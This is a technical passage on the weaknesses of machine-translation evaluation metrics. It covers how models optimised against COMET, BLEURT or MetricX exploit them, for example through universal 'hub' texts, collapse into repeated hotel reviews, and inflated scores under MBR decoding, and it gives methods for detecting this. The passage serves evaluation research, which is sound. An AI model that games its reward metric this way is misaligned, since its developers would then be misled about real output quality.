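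Caglayan and colleagues also tested whether metrics score human text above machine text. They scored each human caption against the other four for the same image, then scored a captioning model's output against the same sets of four. The human captions averaged 19.5 BLEU and the model's 30.3. The model also scored higher on CIDEr-D (1.05 against 0.88) and BERTScore (0.61 against 0.55). In Chinese–English translation, human translators got 38.2 BLEU and Google Translate 41.8, although the humans scored slightly higher on METEOR and CIDEr-D. The captioning model probably scored higher because one person often mentions something the other four left out, while a model trained on many captions writes a typical one.

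Scoring above human references is therefore weak evidence that a system writes better than people do, but it does not always mean the metric is faulty. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined expert error annotations from the annual WMT translation competition. The human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. In translation, establishing whether the system output or the reference is better now requires human ratings.

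### What current metrics miss

Even crude edits still make current metrics give the wrong scores. *Remedy-R* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) collects the scores that several metrics give to outputs that should score near the bottom of the scale. MetricX runs from −25 to 0 and the others from 0 to 100. GEMBA-ESA prompts the language model GPT-4 to find errors and then give a score. Remedy-R, the researchers' own metric, is a language model that writes an analysis before it scores.

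| Metric | Empty output | Source copied | Wrong language | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 57.0 | 69.9 | 67.8 | 45.2 |
| COMETKiwi | 54.9 | 52.2 | 82.6 | 42.0 |
| XCOMET | 73.8 | 82.0 | 85.7 | 20.3 |
| MetricX-24 | −9.6 | −12.6 | −3.1 | −24.2 |
| GEMBA-ESA | 14.0 | 11.1 | 14.3 | 1.3 |
| Remedy-R (32B) | 0.0 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 1.3 |

XCOMET gives an empty output 74 out of 100, even though its training data included synthetic examples of this kind of failure. All four dedicated neural metrics penalise output in the wrong language too lightly, and this was the failure that came to dominate Liu and colleagues' MetricX run. The two metrics that prompt or train a language model to explain its judgement do much better, but they take more compute to run on every sample.

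How leniently a metric scores output in the wrong language also depends on which language it is. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave COMET-22 translations from English in languages other than the one requested. When the requested language was Russian, a correct translation scored 0.853, a Ukrainian one 0.797 and a Chinese one 0.536. A fluent Russian sentence unrelated to the source scored 0.463. A developer who tests only with a distant language would underestimate the problem. The researchers recommend scoring empty outputs as zero and running a language identifier.

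Smaller errors are harder, and the results depend on the kind of error and the language:

- *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (2025) had GPT-4o insert errors into translations of idioms and tested whether quality estimation ranked the original higher. The quality-estimation version of MetricX-24 managed this about 70% of the time for most errors. COMETKiwi was below 60% for some, where guessing would give 50%.
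- *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) found blind spots for wrong tenses, wrong titles and ancient words translated in their modern sense. Nearly all the metrics tolerated acceptable variation, so the trouble was too little reaction to errors, not too much reaction to rewording.
- In *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025), negating a verb lowered COMET sharply in Tamil and Telugu but barely moved it in other Indian languages. A result from one language does not carry over to the next.
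- *HoWToBench* (2026) dropped or repeated up to three passages in long pieces of writing. BLEU, BLEURT and one evaluator built on a language model did not respond reliably.

Kim and colleagues damaged the reference instead of the translation and counted how often the score rose. When they negated a clause, the XCOMET score rose in 7% of cases and the MetricX-24 score in 4%. When they swapped names, the scores rose in 27% and 23% of cases respectively, and they present this as the failure that all metrics share.

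The result for names may be unreliable. The same swaps raised chrF, a metric that counts shared character sequences, by an average of 43 points out of 100. Changing a few names leaves most of a reference as it was, so it cannot bring the reference that much closer to an unchanged translation. The edited references probably differed from the originals in some other way, which would also affect the figures for the learned metrics.

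Tests of this kind cover only the failures that someone thought of. Liu and colleagues' list of MetricX failures includes one that few people would have thought to test, the self-generated reference, where the output contains the same translation twice.

### Letting the metric choose among samples

The next step is to look for bad outputs that the metric scores highly. The developer runs best-of-n sampling on the base model, using the metric to choose the winners, and reads them. This selects for high scores, as training would, without changing the model.

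A standard formula gives the strength of that pressure. For any output, let $u$ be the share of the base model's outputs for that input that score lower. For one random sample, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ samples, its density is $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence from the base model is then

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

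With natural logarithms, this is 0.64 for $n = 4$, 1.84 for $n = 16$ and 3.17 for $n = 64$. The derivation assumes that the samples are all different. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula is in general only an upper bound. For a model with only two equally likely outputs, for instance, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69, however large $n$ is. The formula is close when the model rarely writes the same text twice, so it is more accurate for long responses than for translations of short sentences.

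The formula also shows that the probe falls far short of a long training run. If training reaches a divergence of 3, $n = 64$ gives a similar divergence, but matching a divergence of 20 would require an $n$ of about 1.3 billion. Stiennon and colleagues' comparison of the two methods also showed that outputs can differ even at equal divergence.

A reasonable start is 64 samples for each of 200 inputs. The winners for $n = 4$ and $n = 16$ can be picked from the first 4 and first 16 samples in each batch, without generating more. The reader compares each winner with a random sample for the same input and notes differences in length and language, numbers and names that do not match the source, added or missing content, repeated phrases, and stock openings. The pairs with the widest score gaps are worth reading first. If a feature becomes steadily more common from $n = 1$ to $n = 64$, training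 will probably make it more common too. The saved scores can also be used to make a forecast with the covariance rule.

Best-of-n can only select texts that the base model already writes, and it can make any of them at most $n$ times as common. At $n = 64$, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 outputs would appear in no more than 0.64% of the winners, or about one of the 200 winners. A reader could easily miss it, but prolonged training might make it appear in most outputs.

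Minimum Bayes risk decoding is a useful variant for metrics that need a reference, because the samples serve as one another's references. With a set $C$ of samples for the input $x$, the winner is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{h \in C} \; \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{h' \in C} u(x, h, h')$$

Here $u$ is the metric. If most samples have the right date, a sample with the wrong date differs from most of its references and should not get the highest score. If it does, the metric probably gives too little weight to dates.

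Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used this method on two versions of COMET, with 100 samples for each of about 1,000 sentences in each direction between English and German. They noticed wrong numbers and names in the selected translations. One gave 1980 instead of 1970 as the year a musician left a band, and another misspelled President Tebboune's name as "Tebboene". The method selected these translations even though most of the samples had the correct form.

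They then counted matches automatically, comparing numbers with the source and people's names with the reference. The table gives F1 scores for English-to-German translation. Beam search, the usual way to find a likely translation, uses no metric.

| Selection method | Numbers | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 95.7 | 70.0 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 93.4 | 62.4 |
| MBR with BLEU | 91.4 | 62.5 |
| MBR with COMET (2020) | 89.1 | 54.2 |
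| MBR with COMET (2021) | 77.1 | 53.3 |

Some mismatches are false alarms, such as "3 pm" translated as "15:00", and even the human references scored only 93.5 on numbers. Amrhein and Sennrich therefore checked every flagged number by hand. Real errors made up 4.4% of numbers when the metric was BLEU, 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with the 2021 version. The n-gram metrics led to fewer wrong numbers because a wrong digit breaks a match just as any other wrong word does.

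The researchers confirmed the pattern seen in the winners by changing digits, letters and whole words in the human reference and measuring how much its average score against the 100 samples fell. With the 2020 COMET, the score fell by an average of 0.232 for changes to ordinary nouns, 0.068 for names and 0.037 for numbers. Replacing one digit in a German translation lowered it by only 0.011. Switching to another translator's correct version moved the score by 0.111 on average, sometimes up and sometimes down, so a harmless difference in style could affect the score about ten times as much as a wrong digit.

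Poor samples did not fully explain the difference, because even with real references, a wrong noun lowered the score about five times as much as a wrong number. Retraining COMET on about 61,000 extra examples with such errors raised its F1 score from 54.2 to 60.5 for names and from 89.1 to 90.2 for numbers, but both stayed below chrF++'s scores. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the pretrained language model inside COMET represents different numbers in much the same way. Their results cover one language pair and metrics that are now several years old, but the method works for any metric that compares two texts.

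Someone has to read the outputs that minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding selects, because their metric scores are not a reliable guide to quality. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) showed that MBR inflates scores on the metric used for selection and on related metrics.

### Searching for texts that score well on any input

The worst fault a metric can have is to give some text a high score regardless of the input, because a generator trained on that metric can learn to produce that text for every input.

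A metric can be tested without a neural network by searching for one sentence that scores well as the answer to every test item. Caglayan and colleagues searched training captions for the sentence with the highest BLEU when used this way. For a set of 670 short videos, it was "A man is playing", which scored 30.6 BLEU, compared with 47.9 for the best captioning system of the time. The gap was much wider on CIDEr-D, where the sentence scored 0.15 and the system 0.78. On a set of everyday dialogues, answering every turn with "Where do you want to go?" scored 3.8 BLEU, not far below a trained model's 4.5.

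Learned metrics can fail much more badly. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models on each of six metrics. They used minimum risk training, a method related to reinforcement learning, to shift probability towards the better-scoring of 12 candidate translations for each sentence. When they trained an English–German model on BLEURT, its BLEURT score rose by 15% while its BLEU score fell to zero.

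The model had learned to produce two almost identical German hotel reviews, which made up 1,075 of its 3,003 test translations. Both praise the hotel's location and helpful staff and contain the nonexistent word "hilfehilfsbereit". One scored 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you."

Yan and colleagues traced the reviews to the translation model's training data, which contained many similar ones. The model could therefore produce such sentences easily, and training reinforced them because BLEURT scored them highly. They suspect that BLEURT's training data had a similar bias. Training on BARTScore, which rates a text by the probability that a language model assigns to it, led to a different universal translation, "Mallorca!" repeated over and over. The model did not collapse when trained on the other metrics they tried, or when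 trained on BLEURT to translate into English.

They proposed two remedies. One was to keep likelihood training in the objective, which worked best with a weight of 40% or 60%. BLEU and BERTScore then held steady while the learned metrics rose. The other was to train on two metrics together. Combining BLEURT with BERTScore avoided the collapse, and combining BLEURT with COMET raised scores on COMET and on UniTE, another learned metric, by about 14.5%. These last gains are weaker evidence than they appear, because COMET was part of the reward and UniTE uses the same pretrained model as COMET.

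To check for universal translations, Yan and colleagues measured the entropy of the model's output sentences over the whole test set. If all 3,003 outputs are different, the entropy is $\log_2 3003$, or 11.55 bits. The human references and the models trained on either combined reward reached that value, while the model trained on BLEURT alone reached 6.58 bits, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences. The check takes little compute but counts only exact copies as repeats. The two hotel reviews count as different sentences because they differ by one capital letter, so a model that varied its review slightly each time would pass.

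A developer can also search for such texts without training a generator. In *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text*, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2025) first found the vector that COMET scores highest on average across a test set. They used a second network to convert it into a Japanese sentence, then replaced tokens one by one wherever that raised the score. The result is a jumble of Czech, Japanese, Chinese and emoji. On a new English–Japanese test set, the jumble scored 79.1 on COMET, while real translations by M2M100, a small multilingual model, scored 71.4. On chrF, the jumble scored 2.7 and the translations 21.4. *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP* (2026) found a similar text for image captioning that matched or beat human captions on CLIP similarity for many pictures.

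These jumbles show what can score well on a metric, but a translation model is very unlikely to write one by chance, so they may never come up in training. The hotel review was more dangerous because the model was already likely to write it. It therefore takes less effort to search the base model's own samples, scoring each one against the sources and references of unrelated inputs and reading any that still score well.

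A short trial run may not reveal the problem. Early in Yan and colleagues' English–German run, before the collapse, COMET and UniTE were rising along with BLEURT, and only BLEU and BERTScore had begun to fall.

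## Scoring the output with metrics that were not optimised

After training, developers usually score the outputs with a held-out metric and, if that score has risen too, tend to conclude that the text has improved. This conclusion is safe only if the optimised metric and the held-out one have different errors. COMET, COMETKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX are all trained on similar ratings, so a translation that one of them scores too highly may also score well on the others.

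Pombal and colleagues call this problem metric interference. It is direct when the metric picks among finished outputs, as in MBR decoding, and indirect when the metric affects the model's parameters through the choice of training data or a reward. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic rankings may favour systems that pick their outputs with metrics.

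### How two metrics can rise together

Suppose that a target metric $T$ and a held-out metric $H$ each equal the true quality $Q$ plus an error, so $T = Q + E_T$ and $H = Q + E_H$, and that neither error depends on quality. By the covariance rule, stronger optimisation changes the averages at these rates:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[Q] = \text{Var}_\lambda(Q), \qquad \frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[H] = \text{Var}_\lambda(Q) + \text{Cov}_\lambda(E_H, E_T)$$

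The last term is the error that the metrics share. The table shows the rates for some invented values, with the variance of the target metric's error fixed at 4.

| Average | Quality varies a lot (variance 4) | Quality varies little (variance 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 4 | 0.5 |
| Target metric | 8 | 4.5 |
| Held-out metric, shared errors (covariance 2) | 6 | 2.5 |
| Held-out metric, unrelated errors (covariance 0) | 4 | 0.5 |
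| Held-out metric, opposed errors (covariance −1) | 3 | −0.5 |

A held-out metric that shares errors with the optimised metric overstates the improvement by half when the quality of the generator's outputs varies a lot. When the outputs are all about equally good, shared error accounts for four fifths of that metric's gain. If a held-out metric's errors are opposed to those of the optimised metric, its score can fall while the text improves.

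Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, compared held-out metrics with human ratings. They had the language model Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 translations of each source text, used a metric to choose one, and compared it with greedy decoding, which takes the likeliest token at each step. When they chose with the reference-free version of MetricX, XCOMET rose from 82.3 to 84.4 and COMETKiwi from 76.8 to 78.3, averaged over 14 language pairs. Yet human raters, who marked errors in translations of 400 texts for each of six pairs, judged the chosen translations worse than the greedy ones. COMET-22 and BLEURT fell by 0.8 and 1.7 points, so some neural metrics reflected the loss of quality. Choosing with any of seven other single metrics did not generally beat greedy decoding either.

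In one Chinese source message, a seller says that an item has not shipped yet but can go out in the afternoon. MBR decoding with MetricX or XCOMET chose a translation in which the seller does not have the item in stock. The rater deducted 11 points from this translation and one point from the greedy translation. Both MetricX and XCOMET scored the wrong translation higher, so checking the output of one with the other would have missed the error. COMETKiwi and COMET-22 scored it lower, even though they belong to the same family as XCOMET. Whether two metrics belong to the same family is therefore only a rough guide to which errors they share.

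Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations chosen by MBR decoding. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that greedy translations have since become so good that there is less to gain, while the metrics are still biased. That matches the right-hand column of the table. Choosing by average rank across a mixed group of metrics did beat greedy decoding in the human evaluation, probably because some of the metrics' errors cancelled out. But a developer who does this can no longer use any metric in the group as a held-out check.

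### What decoding with COMET does to other metrics

Pombal and colleagues studied interference from data selection and from decoding, and found stronger effects in decoding. For data selection, they trained the small language model Gemma-2B on 80,000 translation pairs from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or by their scores on COMETKiwi, XCOMET or MetricX. From English to Chinese, the top model on each metric was the one trained on data selected with that metric. With few exceptions, all three of these models also beat the one trained on random data on every metric, so the improvement was probably real even though the ranking of the three was unreliable.

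Self-preference was weaker in the other three language pairs, where the model trained on COMETKiwi's selection had the best score in 26 of 27 comparisons, including most of those on XCOMET and MetricX.

For decoding, they sampled 20 translations of each text from the translation model Tower-v2-7B and applied MBR decoding with different metrics. The table shows the English-to-Chinese results. Lower MetricX scores are better.

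| Decoding | COMET | BLEURT | COMETKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 87.27 | 1.40 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 87.95 | 1.30 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 87.61 | 1.29 | 38.91 | 39.14 |

MBR decoding with COMET raised COMET by 1.16 points. Between ordinary systems, a gap of over one point would mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. COMETKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX also improved, but chrF and BLEU each fell by about four points. A developer would therefore have reported a confirmed improvement with XCOMET as the held-out metric, but a decline with chrF.

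Correlations between metrics do not predict this pattern well. Among translations of the same source, COMET has a rank correlation of 0.75 with BLEURT, 0.69 with MetricX, 0.67 with chrF, 0.62 with XCOMET and 0.56 with COMETKiwi. Yet under COMET decoding, COMETKiwi rose, chrF fell sharply, and BLEURT fell slightly (although it rose on the other three language pairs). A correlation measured on ordinary outputs reflects both agreement about quality and shared error, and only the shared error misleads a developer, so a low correlation does not prove that two metrics are independent.

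Results for individual segments, the pieces of text that the metrics score, show where the averages come from. Pombal and colleagues first compared greedy translations from the 70-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Tower-v2, where no metric had caused the difference. COMET and chrF changed in the same direction on over 70% of segments. When they compared COMET decoding with greedy decoding, agreement was about 63%, and on roughly a third of segments COMET scored the COMET-decoded translation higher while chrF did not. Segments with no change in chrF gained almost two COMET points on average.

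That gain could have reflected real improvements that chrF cannot detect. To test this, the researchers compared COMET with human scores of English-to-Chinese translations from 2024. They found the same distortion, so at least part of the COMET gain was spurious. MBR decoding with BLEURT also distorted COMET scores, though less strongly.

Judges built on language models have the same problem. In Chinese-to-English translation, decoding with the judge Prometheus 2 raised its own score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78. Decoding with another judge, InstructScore, also raised its own score and lowered COMET, to 81.00. Decoding with either judge slightly raised the other judge's score.

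### Why a lower BLEU score does not prove harm

The drops in BLEU and chrF do not prove that the translations got worse, because freer wording also lowers both scores. In Kovacs and colleagues' study, chrF's rank correlation with human scores was only 0.04 for both Chinese to English and English to German. XCOMET's correlations were also low, at 0.28 and 0.11 respectively.

Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, found that human ratings and BLEU disagreed. They sampled up to 1,024 translations per source from Qwen2.5 models of five sizes and kept the one with the highest COMETKiwi score. Averaged over six language pairs, BLEU rose until about 16 to 32 samples and then declined slightly. Four bilingual annotators rated 50 English-to-Japanese segments per setting on a scale from 0 to 100. The 7-billion-parameter model's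 average rating rose from 44.7 with one sample to 67.4 with 1,024, just above the 67.1 of the 32-billion-parameter model with one sample. A smaller model never had a higher BLEU score than a larger one, so BLEU did not reflect most of this gain.

English-to-Icelandic translation gave the opposite result. As the number of samples grew, all the neural metrics rose steadily, while BLEU and chrF++ fell sharply for every model except the largest. The chosen translations often mixed in words from unrelated languages such as Chinese. The drop in BLEU and chrF++ therefore reflected a real loss of quality, and adding more neural metrics would only have increased the false confidence. Average scores alone cannot distinguish this from a harmless change of wording, so someone has to read the translations.

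### Reference-free metrics as generators in disguise

A quality-estimation metric has a further weakness as a check, because it works from the same input as the generator. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that such a metric is itself a generation model. Like a generator, it assigns a score to each pair of input and output, so a search procedure can look for the output with the highest score for each input. A system that found those outputs would be perfect by that metric, even if the text was bad.

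Prism-src scores an output by the average log-probability that one particular translation model gives it, so ordinary beam search with that model easily finds outputs that score close to the maximum. One German sentence describes a man who is not ill but has a bad hangover. The search translated the hangover as "one powerful cat", because *Kater* can mean either "hangover" or "tomcat". This translation scored −0.4, higher than the correct human reference, which scored −1.6. From German to English, only one of the competing systems scored lower on Prism-src than the human references.

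The researchers then used each metric's top-scoring output as a reference, and used BERTScore to measure how close other systems came to it. The resulting system scores had an average correlation of 0.95 with Prism-src and 0.92 with COMET-QE, an early quality-estimation version of COMET. Scoring a system with either metric is thus almost the same as measuring its similarity to the metric's own best output, so a system is penalised for differing from that output even when it writes something better.

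A metric's bias towards translations that resemble its own best output may do little harm if that output is decent, because similarity to it will then track quality, as similarity to a human reference does. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work on Prism-src found no evidence that the bias had harmed the metric's ranking of systems. They also judged the optimised outputs with reference-based metrics because new human ratings would have been too expensive.

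"On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text" recommends using reference-free metrics to diagnose a model's behaviour but not to measure progress. The same advice applies when choosing a held-out metric. If the reward was a reference-free metric, a rise in another one is little evidence that the output improved, whereas a new human reference contains information that neither the generator nor the reward had.

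### Reward models are metrics too

*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward models and evaluation metrics are the same kind of tool, studied by two research communities. Both give an output a score meant to match human judgement. In the paper's citation analysis, fewer than 10% of the papers each community cited came from the other.

This separation has practical drawbacks. A benchmark for reward models included a set of hard translation comparisons, but its creators had not tested any translation metric on them. Gehrmann ran the 2022 version of COMETKiwi, which has 550 million parameters. It picked the better translation in 86% of English-to-Chinese pairs, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. From Chinese to English, it did so in only 59%, compared with 77% for GPT-4o, so how strong a baseline the specialised metric provides depends on the translation direction.

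Another of Gehrmann's experiments bears directly on the choice of held-out judges. Several language models decided whether a summary was supported by its article, and they matched the human label 70% to 74% of the time. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other in 89% of cases, while human raters agreed with one another in 73%. If two judges each had 72% accuracy and independent errors, they would agree only about 60% of the time:

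$$0.72^2 + 0.28^2 \approx 0.60$$

Agreement of 89% at that accuracy means that when one judge differs from the human label, the other also differs from it in about 80% of cases. Judges from two different companies are therefore far from independent, although some of the human labels are probably wrong, which would make the judges' errors look more alike than they are.

Gehrmann wants the two communities to share methods but keep their scorers separate, citing Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports an example. The organisers had included GEMBA-ESA partly to reduce the bias towards systems that choose their outputs with metrics, but some participants had already used it as a reward.

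### Choosing held-out metrics and reading the disagreements

The developer should first list every metric used as a reward, to filter the training data, to choose the final checkpoint, or in decoding. None of these is held out. The developer should then look up what each remaining candidate has in common with the listed metrics.

| Metric | Underlying network | Human ratings in training | Reference |
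|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, chrF | none | none | required |
| BLEURT-20 | RemBERT | direct assessment | required |
| COMET-22 | XLM-R | direct assessment | required |
| COMETKiwi (2022) | InfoXLM | direct assessment | not used |
| XCOMET-XL | XLM-R XL | direct assessment and MQM | optional |
| MetricX-24 | mT5 | direct assessment and MQM | optional |
| GEMBA-ESA | a general language model | none specific to the metric | not used |

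Papers differ on these details, so they are worth checking in the documentation for the exact version of the metric. For example, Gehrmann gives COMETKiwi's encoder as InfoXLM, while Tan and colleagues give it as XLM-R.

A reasonable set has one metric that was not trained on ratings, one learned metric that uses references and is built on a different network from the reward, and one language-model judge unrelated to both the reward and the generator. For a generator trained on COMETKiwi, that could mean chrF, MetricX with new human references, and a judge from another model family. MetricX is not fully independent, because it shares rating data with COMETKiwi. The developer should choose the set before training, so that the results cannot influence the choice.

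References matter most for comparing individual outputs. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie and colleagues (2025) found that large language models did well at ranking whole systems, but standard reference-based metrics were better at scoring single segments.

The developer then scores the base model's output and the trained model's output for each input and plots the change in the target metric against the change in each held-out metric. Next, the developer calculates the share of inputs on which the target metric rises and the held-out metric falls, and compares it with the share in a control, such as a comparison of a larger and a smaller model that were not optimised against any metric. The control is needed because COMET and chrF disagree on many segments even without such optimisation. If the share is clearly higher than in the control,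 the metrics have started to diverge.

A method from Kocmi and colleagues uses disagreement between metrics to help find the segments worth reading. For each source paragraph, they ranked all the systems' translations by each metric and divided each ranking into ten equal groups. They measured disagreement about a translation as the gap between its best and worst group. For 24% of translations, the gap was six groups or more. A developer with only one model can instead rank several samples per input from the base and trained versions.

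The reader should compare the two versions without knowing which is which, starting with the pairs on which the metrics disagree most. A sensible first batch would be fifty pairs with disagreement and fifty on which every metric rose. The second fifty are needed because an error that all the metrics share, like the seller's missing stock, causes no disagreement.

### Correcting the target metric's score

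Pombal and colleagues propose another remedy, called MINTADJUST, which estimates what the target metric would have scored without interference. It works in three steps:

1. Take translations from one or more models that did not use the target metric, and score them with that metric and with several others.
2. Train a regression model to predict the target metric's score for each translation from the other scores. The researchers used a random forest, which averages many small decision trees.
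3. Score the affected model's translations with the other metrics, and replace the target metric's score with the regression's prediction.

The method needs no human ratings. If translations with a certain combination of chrF, COMETKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX scores normally have a COMET score of about 85, the method assigns about 85 to a translation with that combination, even if its actual COMET score is 90.

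They tested it on 11 language pairs from the 2024 WMT competition, where one Tower-v2 system had used MBR decoding with COMET. Its strong rivals were GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They measured the metric's agreement with human scores using soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, this compares the statistical confidence that one is better according to the human scores with the confidence according to the metric's scores. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

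| Score | Tower-v2 against all rivals | Against strong rivals |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| XCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

MINTADJUST had the highest average in both columns, but against all rivals it led uncorrected COMET by 0.0001. The table also shows that switching to MetricX or XCOMET would have been no better than keeping COMET.

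Accuracy reached 0.8656 when the regression used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems' translations. That was the best of 18 variants on the same test data, so it may partly reflect luck. A plain average of the same kind of metrics, rescaled segment by segment, reached 0.8457.

MINTADJUST's correction fails where all its inputs share the bias. From English to Japanese, its accuracy against the strong rivals was 0.32, compared with 0.70 for chrF. From English to Czech, its accuracy was 0.996, compared with 0.02 for chrF. chrF's accuracy probably varied this much because it ranked Tower-v2 low in every language, which matched the human ranking in some languages and contradicted it in others. MINTADJUST is useful as an additional estimate, but it cannot replace a human comparison.

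### What carries over to reinforcement learning

Pombal and colleagues studied data filtering and decoding, and left preference optimisation (training directly on preferred outputs) to future work. The mechanism should also apply to reinforcement learning, because the shared-error term in the covariance formula does not depend on how high-scoring outputs became more common. The size of the effect does not carry over, however. Pombal and colleagues expect interference to be stronger when a metric is used to select outputs directly than when it is used in training, but long training can change a model's outputs much more than choosing among 20 samples can.

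The available results from reinforcement learning show the same pattern. When Liu and colleagues trained a model with MetricX and a language check, XCOMET rose by five points, but the model added invented material to its translations. Tan and colleagues repeated the COMETKiwi training from *MT-R1-Zero* and compared the result with the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model of the same size, although training may have started from a different model. On English-to-Chinese translation at 7 billion parameters, the trained model scored better on XCOMET (78.0 against 73.6) and MetricX, but worse on BLEU (27.8 against 35.2). At 3 billion parameters, it scored worse on all three, so a related metric does not always improve with the reward.

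Kocmi and colleagues suspect that a reward based on XCOMET and GEMBA may explain why one WMT25 system ranked higher in automatic evaluation than in human evaluation. WMT26 (2026) announced that it would not release preliminary rankings based on automatic metrics.

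## Measuring how the text itself has changed

When COMETKiwi rises and BLEU falls, the wording has changed, but the scores do not show how. A developer can find out by counting features of the text itself, such as words, passive sentences, list items and wrong dates.

The comparison needs a fixed set of inputs, say 500, that were not used in training. The base model and the optimised model each write one output per input, with the same prompt, temperature and length limit, because a difference in any of these can look like an effect of training. The developer then removes anything a reader would not see, such as a reasoning section. It also helps to sample the base model a second time, because comparing its two sets of outputs shows how much each measure varies by chance. A test that keeps finding differences between those two sets is faulty.

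### Measuring form

| Measure | How to compute it | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Length | words per output and per sentence | padding, omissions, outputs that break off |
| Repetition | share of an output's three-word sequences that occurred earlier in the same output | loops |
| Vocabulary diversity | different words divided by all words | a shrinking stock of words |
| Copying | share of the output's four-word sequences that also occur in the source | untranslated text, summaries pasted together from the article |
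| Part-of-speech sequences | frequency of each run of grammatical tags, such as article, noun, verb | overuse of one construction |
| Parse depth | most grammatical links between a sentence's main verb and any other word | fragments, tangled sentences |
| Syntactic templates | tag sequences that recur across many outputs | formulaic prose |
| Punctuation and layout | dashes, headings, list items and bold type per 1,000 words | formatting that nobody asked for |
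| Perplexity | how poorly an unrelated language model predicts the text | garbled text |

Length affects several of the other measures. "The committee postponed the vote on Monday" has six different words out of seven, so its ratio of different words to total words is 0.86. Writing the sentence twice lowers the ratio to 0.43, and a long text repeats common words more than a short one does. One remedy is to average the ratio over segments of equal length. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, include this version in their software library for training generators.

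Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $q$ is a language model unrelated to the generator or the reward. Ramamurthy and colleagues rewarded a model for continuing film reviews in a positive tone. Without a KL penalty, the model easily earned high rewards, but perplexity rose. A fall in perplexity can also be a bad sign, because repeated phrases are easy to predict.

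Parse depth depends on the parser, and most parsers will assign a structure to any string of words, even an ungrammatical one. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, instead used the English Resource Grammar, which linguists wrote by hand and which rejects ungrammatical strings. The share of sentences it rejects can serve as only a rough measure of grammaticality, because the grammar's average accuracy is 94%.

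Syntactic templates capture repetition that word counts miss. "The vote was postponed by the committee" and "the report was written by the lawyer" have different nouns and main verbs but the same sequence of part-of-speech tags: article, noun, past-tense verb, participle, preposition, article, noun. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, define a template as a tag sequence that occurs at least a set number of times in a collection of texts. They looked for sequences of four to eight tags and kept the 100 most frequent.

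They report three statistics. The template rate is the share of texts that contain at least one template. Templates per token is the average number of templates in a text divided by the average text length, which adjusts for long texts having more chances to contain one. The compression ratio is the size of the full sequence of tags divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip. Repetitive sequences compress well, so a higher ratio means less variety.

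The template rate can be too close to its maximum to rise much after training. When OLMo-7B Instruct summarised film reviews, between 95.8% and 97.8% of its summaries contained a six-tag template, whatever the sampling settings. In such cases, templates per token would be more informative. The developer should also score both models with the same list of templates, because each model's own 100 most frequent templates will always be common in its own text.

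Shaib and colleagues found that 76% of the templates in generated text also appeared in the model's pre-training data, compared with 35% of the templates in human-written text. An optimised model therefore probably used most of its templates before optimisation, so only an increase in templates over the base model counts as a change.

### Structural and semantic drift

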